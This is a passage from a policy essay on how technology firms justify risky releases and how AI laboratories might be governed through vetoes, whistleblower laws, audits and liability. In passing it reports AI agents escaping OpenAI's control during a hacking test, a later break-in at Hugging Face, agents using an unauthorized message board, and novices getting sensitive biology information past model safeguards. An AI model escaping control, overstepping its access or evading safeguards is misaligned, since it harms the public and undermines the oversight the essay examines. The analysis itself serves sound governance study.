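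A federal appeals court rejected this in September 2013, in *Joffe v. Google*. It held that "radio communication" in its ordinary sense is mainly something people listen to, and doesn't cover data passing between a laptop and a router. The court added that Wi-Fi data isn't "readily accessible" in the everyday sense, because the signal doesn't travel far and most people wouldn't know how to decode it, as EPIC's *Ben Joffe v. Google* explains.

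The technology policy think tank ITIF (2013) replied that a television set is also a sophisticated decoder, yet nobody doubts that unscrambled television is public. This is a fair criticism of the court's point about expertise, but unlike a television broadcast, an email sent to a doctor from home isn't meant for strangers.

The judges dropped that part in December 2013 and kept only the ruling on "radio communication". So the final opinion doesn't settle whether unencrypted Wi-Fi is public in the ordinary sense. The court also didn't find Google liable, because it was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue.

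### Contextual integrity and aggregation

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people can reasonably object when someone uses information that was never secret, a problem she called "privacy in public" in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998). She later explained the objection with her theory of contextual integrity, under which information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from. Five things describe any such movement: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Changing any of them can break a norm even if the information stays the same.

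In the United States, for example, anyone may look up whether a neighbour voted, yet many people would think it wrong for a researcher to print the names of non-voters in a newspaper, as Bit by Bit's *Privacy* notes. Clearview changes how the data is used as well as who sees it. Someone posts a holiday picture for friends, and the company sends it to a police officer to identify a person in the background.

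In a passage collected by Internet2, Nissenbaum proposes comparing an old practice with a new one by how well each serves the values of the setting. This answers the objection that norms can be bad or out of date, and that a theory protecting them could forbid every improvement. Doctors, for instance, must report certain diseases to health officials, which departs from strict confidentiality but serves public health. The comparison makes the theory more sensible but less decisive, since people who disagree about what policing is for will also disagree about Clearview.

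*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) also lists aggregation among the ways digital technology disturbs the flow of information. Facts that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together. Suppose a woman lives in a town of 100,000 people, where one resident in 100 is her age, one in 100 has her job and one in 100 goes to her gym. If the three facts are unrelated, the expected number of other residents who match on all of them is 100,000 ÷ 100³, or 0.1. Each fact alone leaves about a thousand candidates, but the three together will usually identify her.

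The argument that the data was already public holds when a product repeats information on roughly the terms on which people released it. It fails when the product's value comes from finding, decoding or combining information in ways that were not practical before, which is what Clearview's customers pay for.

### Dangerous knowledge and the internet-only comparison

The same argument comes up at AI laboratories when a model can explain something dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon. If the answer is in any textbook, refusing to give it frustrates students without stopping anyone from causing harm. But a model can also choose among sources, combine them and tell a beginner what went wrong, so it may provide help that isn't on the internet even when every fact is.

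Researchers test this by measuring uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as an increase in what people can do because they have access to AI. Typically, they give one group a model and the internet, give another only the internet, and set both the same tasks. If the group with the model does no better, that supports the argument that the information was already public. The comparison is valuable because its results can also weaken that argument.

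That justification did not hold for written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting everything they could from them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

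Laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models for eight weeks on tasks that mimic the making of a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without, though those with models tended to get further before they stopped. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

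The two results are compatible, because a person can know what to do and still be bad at doing it. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. It also points out that novices aren't the only people who matter. An organized group can pool its skills and turn information into practical ability, and even a small improvement could be significant for a state that already has specialists and equipment.

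Such findings also go out of date. Both trials used models from around mid-2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's later Mythos model scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a biological design test. Anthropic treated this as an early sign of a more dangerous capability, but not as sufficient evidence of one.

A trial of this kind also can't show how many people will try, because researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt. A model on the market might encourage people who would otherwise not have bothered. If 100 people attempt something dangerous and 1% succeed, the expected number of successes is one. If a model raises the success rate to 1.4% and doubles the number of attempts, the expected number rises to 2.8. The trial would have detected only the higher success rate, which by itself would raise the expected number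 to 1.4.

The result also depends on what counts as the internet. If the comparison group may use rivals' models, each new model will appear to add very little, even if all of them together have added a great deal. Every laboratory could then truthfully call its own contribution small. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

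Laboratories sometimes act on uplift results. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The trials were a meaningful test because their results could have supported lighter safeguards instead.

### Fixing it later

Some faults appear only when people use a product, so a company that refuses to release anything imperfect may never find them. Software is also much easier to repair than a bridge. This makes the fix-later argument reasonable when the company can reverse the harm, will notice it quickly, and starts with few enough people that a bad surprise stays small. Few of the releases met all three conditions:

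| Release | Could the company reverse the harm? | Did it notice and act quickly? | Did it start small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars | No | No, it still had one operator per car five days after a manager's warning | Yes, 40 cars in Tempe |
| Bing's chatbot | Mostly | Not in India, but within days in the United States | Yes, if the Indian test counts |
| OpenAI's flattering update | Mostly, though not what users did on its advice | Yes, within days | No, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users |
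| Street View's Wi-Fi collection | Partly, by locking the data away | No, regulators had to ask | No, it spread to more than 30 countries |
| Instagram's surgery filters | Unclear | No | No |

Uber's engineers fixed their software within six months, at least in a simulation, but Herzberg had already been killed. Face search has a similar problem, because a stalker who has used it to learn a woman's name will still know her name after the company updates the app.

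Starting small protects people, but it also makes rare harms hard to see. If 1,000 people use a product and none comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be about three in 1,000, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Among 500 million users, that rate would mean harm to 1.5 million people. A company therefore has to expand in steps and keep checking for harm at each one.

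The company also has to be willing to withdraw the product, and release makes that harder because people's liking for a feature becomes a reason to keep it. Meta had already switched off the surgery filters when Zuckerberg cited the "clear demand" for them. OpenAI's users had rated the flattering model highly. Google's leaders apparently named no result that would have made them withdraw Bard. Without such a result, "we'll fix it later" only predicts what the company will be willing to do.

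### Unproven harm

It is reasonable to ask critics of new technology for evidence, because they are often wrong. There was no wave of injuries among pilots and divers after Bard launched, and the average adult's mood barely changed in the large experiment on quitting Instagram. Nobody can prove that a product is harmless in every use, so a company that had to do so would never release anything.

Evidence about new products is usually inconclusive, and when it is, whoever has the burden of proof loses. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, far fewer people finished the tasks than the researchers had expected, which left too few successes to compare. Even if access to a model had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

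A trial like this misses such an effect 64% of the time, and when there is no effect, it correctly finds nothing significant about 95% of the time. Someone who thought beforehand that the effect and no effect were equally likely, and who hears only that the result was not statistically significant, should therefore lower the probability of an effect from 50% to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95), or 40%. A company that wants to launch can accurately say that the trial found no significant effect, and an opponent can accurately say that it didn't rule out a doubling.

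Specialists and experienced forecasters didn't foresee this outcome either. They had predicted that 27% of the people with models and 12% of those without would finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that they put the chance of a human-caused outbreak twice as high if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. That estimate deserves caution because their predictions for this trial were so far off.

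Waiting can be worthwhile before anyone has proved harm, if the harm is likely enough. Let *p* be the probability that a product is harmful, *H* the harm that waiting would avoid if it is, and *L* the loss from waiting. Waiting is better when *pH* is greater than *L*, which means *p* must be above *L*/*H*. If the harm would be 20 times as bad as the delay, *p* must be above 5%. If the delay would be half as bad as the harm, as it might be with a promising drug, *p* must be above 50%.

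By this standard Zuckerberg asked for too much evidence. If Meta had kept the surgery filters from children while it tested them, those children would have gone without a camera effect for a few months. The possible harm was a serious disorder, and the experts his company had consulted thought it likely enough to warn about. He could reasonably have demanded more evidence before permanently banning the filters for adults.

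A well-known weakness of the formula is that almost any *p* will justify stopping if *H* is large enough, so anyone could block a product by imagining a big enough disaster. The probability therefore needs support, such as a known mechanism or a test that went wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, people who feared that OpenAI couldn't contain its models had both kinds of support.

### Who holds the evidence

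A company that asks for proof of harm often controls the evidence. It owns the records, decides which studies to run and sees the results first. In the Street View case, the FCC accused Google of withholding an email in which Doe openly discussed his review of payload data with a senior manager. Google denied obstructing the investigation and blamed the FCC for delays. According to EPIC, the FCC relied on Google's statements instead of examining the data its cars had collected in the United States. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog urged a Senate subcommittee to offer Doe immunity in return for his testimony.

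Doe had the right to stay silent, but the FCC then cited the unanswered questions as a reason for not acting, so the gaps in the evidence helped the company that held most of it. Meta benefited in the same way when it ended Project Mercury and kept the result to itself. Zuckerberg could say he had seen no data on the filters partly because Meta apparently hadn't run the experiment, though it could have.

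A company can have honest reasons for keeping evidence private, such as its users' privacy or, in Anthropic's case, the fear of helping rivals build faster. But it can't then treat the public's lack of evidence as a sign that the product is safe. The unproven-harm argument is strongest when the company has allowed a test that could have found harm, as Meta did when it helped outside economists pay 35,000 people to leave Facebook or Instagram.

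The trial by Hong and colleagues is another good example. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund it but had no authority over its design. The researchers registered their main question in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used a model. They also published their calculation of how likely the trial was to miss a real effect.

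## What the record implies for governing AI laboratories

Firms whose staff warned of harm had rarely restricted their own choices in advance, the way Hong and colleagues did with their trial. At Uber, Meta and Google, the people who received a warning were usually also responsible for the product it might delay. Most proposals for governing AI laboratories aim to separate those roles or to increase the consequences for leaders who ignore warnings.

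### Which warnings prevailed

Few of the internal warnings changed a decision. Employees got Google to leave Project Maven, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns about it.

A staff revolt at Google and the escape of OpenAI's agents had made it harder for the firms to go ahead, which probably explains these successes better than the quality of the evidence does. The employees who opposed Maven succeeded without test results, while the advisers on Nimbus lost even though they described exactly what Google would be unable to see. Both firms could also stop without giving up much, since Google only had to let a contract expire and OpenAI could go on selling its earlier models.

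Two cases can't establish a rule, especially when most of the warnings that firms heed stay private.

### Apple's photo scanning

Objections from outside the company led Apple to give up a plan to check photographs stored in iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. Under the plan, which it announced in August 2021, Apple would review any matches and report the user to law enforcement. Fortune (2021) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other privacy advocates warned that the technology could be used to look for other things. Apple's plan to bring in an auditor didn't reassure them, because they objected to the approach itself.

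*Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (MacRumors, 2022) reported that Apple paused the plan after a month and dropped it in December 2022. Apple gave its fullest explanation in a letter of August 2023, reprinted in Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's photographs would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He added that a tool built for one kind of content could later be used to search for political or religious material, and that scanning on other platforms had wrongly implicated parents who shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

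The good-purpose argument was unusually strong here, and Apple still gave way to its critics. It did so despite opposition from Sarah Gardner, founder of a child protection group called the Heat Initiative, who wanted Apple to detect abuse images in iCloud and was planning a campaign against the company. Apple's letter was a reply to her. But Apple had announced the plan before putting it into use, so critics could attack it while it was still easy to abandon. Abandoning it also suited Apple because the company had advertised on a Las Vegas billboard that "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone."

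### GPT-2 and the misuse that didn't come

In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text, because people might misuse it. The feared misuse mostly did not happen. Some researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review.

The company then released GPT-2 in stages. It published a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) early in the year, a version with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change its plan to release the full model.

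By November OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of ten. The score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million version, but only to 6.91 for the full model, so the last step seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that misuse was possible.

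Misuse was also hard to detect, so some could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of text from the full model, a rate the company considered too unreliable for the detector to be used alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one text in 100 came from the model, it would flag 95 machine-written texts and 495 human ones in every 10,000. Only 16% of the flagged texts would be machine-written.

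Even so, the fears about GPT-2 look exaggerated, and the case is evidence against giving staff more power to stop releases. The mistake did little harm, since the public waited nine months for a model that wrote somewhat better than the ones it already had.

### A right to stop a release

When Google's reviewers recommended against launching Bard, their manager reportedly removed the recommendation. At Uber, one person ran the road tests and was also responsible for their safety. Barkett and colleagues propose that safety staff report to people who aren't responsible for launch dates. Those staff could delay or halt a release, and managers under pressure to ship could not overrule them. Barkett and colleagues also recommend releasing in stages, with fresh evidence of safety before each one, so that the burden of proof stays with those who want to continue.

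American law doesn't require this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer reviews risks when it decides to deploy a model, but the developer chooses who makes that decision. New York's RAISE Act originally went further and banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state removed the ban in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

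Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to general-purpose models, order companies to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). These powers are too new to have much of a record.

There is little evidence that an internal veto works. Microsoft allegedly tested a model in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. If so, a company can bypass a veto by calling a release a test. A veto would be harder to bypass if a launch required something only its holder could provide, such as the credentials that put a model online.

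A veto can also lose its force while the rules stay the same. Frimpong uses the term "ethics suppression" for formal oversight that hardly affects a firm's decisions. He lists several ways it can happen, including schedules too short for a real review and ethics teams that can only advise. It differs from ethics washing, in which a firm adopts principles mainly to impress outsiders. The distinction is useful, but he relies on public documents, which would rarely mention a reviewer's success if it drew no public attention.

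### Written answers to objections

Some people who gave warnings got no answer. Mark Zuckerberg didn't reply to Arturo Béjar's email about teenagers, and there is no known reply to Robbie Miller's email about Uber's cars. Barkett and colleagues want firms to record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship.

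A good answer to an internal risk warning would give the reason for going ahead and say what evidence would change the decision. Writing this down before the launch would make it much easier to tell a justification from a rationalization later. It would also be a much smaller burden than an audit or a delay.

Answering a warning doesn't make anyone safer if the reason given is bad. When the two OpenAI employees complained about monitoring, executives cited the release schedule. NASA had many signed waivers for its booster joints before the Challenger disaster. The more important part of the proposal is probably that someone without a deadline reads the warning and the answer.

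SB 53 requires large developers to have a limited process for handling internal warnings. A developer must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, and must give those who do monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

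That timetable suits slow problems better than fast ones. In 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face began only 14 days after the alert that OpenAI's staff traced to agents in a hacking test.

### Protection for people who report

Laws that protect whistleblowers address a different failure, in which staff stay silent or stop at their manager's refusal because they fear for their jobs. The main rules vary widely:

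| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody specifically | Not applicable | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
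| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | AI security vulnerabilities or violations | A bill, still in committee in June 2026 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

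In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) argues that this bar is far too high and that the law leaves out contractors, consultants and outside auditors. She also complains that it doesn't clearly provide for back pay or damages. She is less convincing when she suggests that harm on that scale must happen before the law protects a report, because the law covers reports of a risk. The law also leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else.

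Even so, SB 53 would not cover many of the earlier warnings. It doesn't address a social network's effect on teenagers. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, so it would not have protected Google employees who reported dangers from lawful classified work. The two OpenAI employees might have had to show that they reasonably feared a billion-dollar cyberattack. Their case would have been easier if OpenAI's published framework promised the monitoring they found missing, because a developer violates the act when it doesn't follow its own framework.

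The law deals well with the argument that information is already public. It excludes information that anyone can get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a laboratory can cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. This prevents laboratories from excusing themselves by citing one another.

SB 53 also shifts the burden of proof to the company. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for independent reasons. This resembles the test for telling a justification from a rationalization.

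New York's final law has no such section, though accounts differ on when lawmakers removed the protections. Cooley attributes the removal to the March 2026 amendments, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says an earlier amendment had already removed them.

Koivula and Koch explain that the European rules cover far more people and allow someone to go public in certain urgent cases. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can also report to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They should hear what the office has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

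Senator Chuck Grassley's office says the federal bill would counter severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage staff from talking to Congress. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of it. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, but the Senate had not acted on the bill since sending it to a committee in May 2025.

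It is too early to say how much these laws help. Most of the known warnings reached executives, so they didn't fail because employees were afraid to speak up, though the record leaves out people who were too afraid to speak. Protection probably matters most after a firm has rejected a warning, when an employee must decide whether to go to the authorities. California keeps such reports out of its public records, and its attorney general won't publish anonymized summaries until 2027.

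### Boeing and the danger of certifying oneself

A firm can follow all its safety procedures and still build something dangerous. Barkett and colleagues take Boeing's 737 MAX as their clearest example. Boeing was competing with the new Airbus A320neo and modified its old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. If the MAX counted as a variant of the 737, airlines could also avoid costly simulator training for their pilots.

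The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Its engineers first intended MCAS to act only in rare cases when the nose pointed steeply upward. Later they expanded its authority and let it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed.

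The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to catch such faults. But Boeing employees acting as its representatives had done much of the safety analysis, and when FAA engineers objected, their managers had overruled them. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI laboratories are in a similar position, because they write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

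The comparison is persuasive about the conflict of interest but weaker as proof that self-certification usually fails. The paper's cases come from well-documented disasters, so they can't show how often such arrangements end badly, a limitation stated in the paper. Boeing and the FAA had worked together for decades with generally good results.

The paper also gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. It describes normalization as something that happens to people who sincerely follow the rules, but it also says that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and the company's culture overrode them. The first problem calls for someone with a fresh view of the evidence, and the second for someone with the power to refuse. An outside examiner might provide both, but one who can only report would provide only the fresh view.

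The people who best understand frontier models are mostly those who build them, so a regulator may be tempted to borrow a firm's own staff, as the FAA did.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent committee of its board oversee everything.

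The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn the measures into law.

In early December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reported. By 31 December each should form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

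Awkwardly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. That might let the auditor influence the standards, but the company still chooses both the auditor and the standards.

Neither California's nor New York's final AI law requires third-party audits, though California's AI policy working group recommended them and New York's original act required one every year.

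Outside examiners have already found problems that the laboratories had missed or understated, as METR did at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But their work depends on the access developers allow, and OpenAI limited what the outsiders studied while Anthropic limited what they could publish. Barkett and colleagues therefore want evaluators who don't need a developer's permission, don't take its money and can publish what they find.

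The paper's model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which could publish an unflattering account of Uber's tests because it is independent of the industry. But the board usually arrives after a crash, so the paper suggests also copying aviation's anonymous, no-fault incident-reporting system to catch earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's staff noticed agents on an unauthorized message board in May 2026, and such a system might have informed people who could connect this with the alert in June.

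### Boards and trusts

OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures meant to keep investors from having final control. Under the arrangement OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the company that sells its models, and a safety committee can hold up a release. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares, elects most of the directors.

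These structures address a failure that a safety team can't fix, in which the chief executive hears the warning and goes ahead anyway. They work only if the directors find out and can enforce their decision.

In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and OpenAI reinstated him within five days. The episode showed that directors with full legal power can lose to staff and a business partner who want the company to carry on, though it didn't test whether a board could stop an unsafe model, because the directors hadn't cited a particular danger. Staff pressure can also favor caution, as it did in 2018 when Google employees opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract.

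Anthropic's trust has not faced a comparable public test. It has a say over decisions that rely heavily on what rivals are doing, which at least gives the trustees a defined moment to object. It is hard to predict whether they would, since they would have to reject an argument that Anthropic's leaders have believed since they founded the company.

Directors also depend on management for information. Altman reportedly didn't tell OpenAI's board about the test in India. California's quarterly reports and the accord's board committees should make it harder for management to leave directors uninformed.

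### Liability and the risk of learning too much

Lawsuits make a company pay for harm that others would otherwise bear, and they force it to hand over its records. Much of what the public knows about Instagram's surgery filters and Project Mercury comes from litigation. But a company that expects to be sued may choose to study its risks less, and Meta did restrict sensitive research after its studies leaked.

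Suppose a study has a probability *q* of finding that a product is harmful. If it does, the company can fix the product and avoid paying future victims an amount *F*, but the study helps past victims win an extra amount *R*. Ignoring the cost of the research, the study loses the company money whenever *R* is greater than *F*. A penalty *P* for skipping the study makes doing it worthwhile only if *P* is greater than *q*(*R* − *F*).

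If *q* is 30%, *R* is $100 million and *F* is $60 million, the penalty must exceed $12 million. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The calculation assumes that nobody else would discover the harm and that the company cares only about money, but it suggests that a duty to do research needs a serious penalty.

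Lawmakers could also make a company liable for what it does, regardless of what it knew. Illinois's biometric privacy law does this, so Facebook could not have avoided the claim over its photo labels by declining to study the harm. This approach works when legislators can name the dangerous act in advance, which is harder for a general-purpose model.

Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a firm worth $2 trillion caused $10 trillion in damage, its owners would bear at most a fifth of the loss. Courts would also act too late. Preventing catastrophes therefore has to depend mostly on rules that apply before release.

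### When a veto does harm

The strongest reason to doubt comparisons with NASA or Boeing is that AI laboratories talk about their risks far more openly. They employ large safety teams, publish unflattering findings and sometimes hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with Astra. Barkett and colleagues accept that the field is much more self-aware than those industries were, but reply that awareness doesn't help if the organization stays the same. They concede that this "is easier to assert than to verify empirically".

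An engineer can take out an O-ring and measure the damage, but often nobody can say whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a fault. As a result, drift is harder to notice, and a worried employee can more easily see danger where there is none.

Staff who can stop a release will sometimes be wrong, and giving the power to more people makes a mistaken block more likely, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model. If their errors are independent and one objection is enough, they will block 40% of safe releases (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Requiring two objections cuts this to about 9%, but it also lets more dangerous models through. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of spotting a real danger, the chance that they block the release falls from 89% to 62%.

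A firm can reduce this trade-off by letting one person order a short pause and requiring more agreement for a long one. OpenAI has a roughly similar rule, which requires a pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Losing half an hour of computing costs little compared with cancelling a product.

People can also misuse a veto or stop using it. A manager might invoke safety to delay a colleague's project, and reviewers who depend on the company for promotion may learn to approve everything. Reviewers outside the company can also become too lenient, as the FAA's deference to Boeing showed. Fixed terms for reviewers and written reasons for their decisions would probably help, since others could then see a pattern of approvals or refusals.

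A veto may hold back only the companies that are careful enough to create one. While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, other developers released larger language models. The delay did OpenAI no lasting damage, since it launched the first hugely popular chatbot three years later. A nine-month delay would set a laboratory back much further now that models improve so quickly. Shared limits would reduce this disadvantage, and the White House accord does so slightly, because six competitors accepted the same dates. But it doesn't bind Chinese laboratories, and a signatory that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty.
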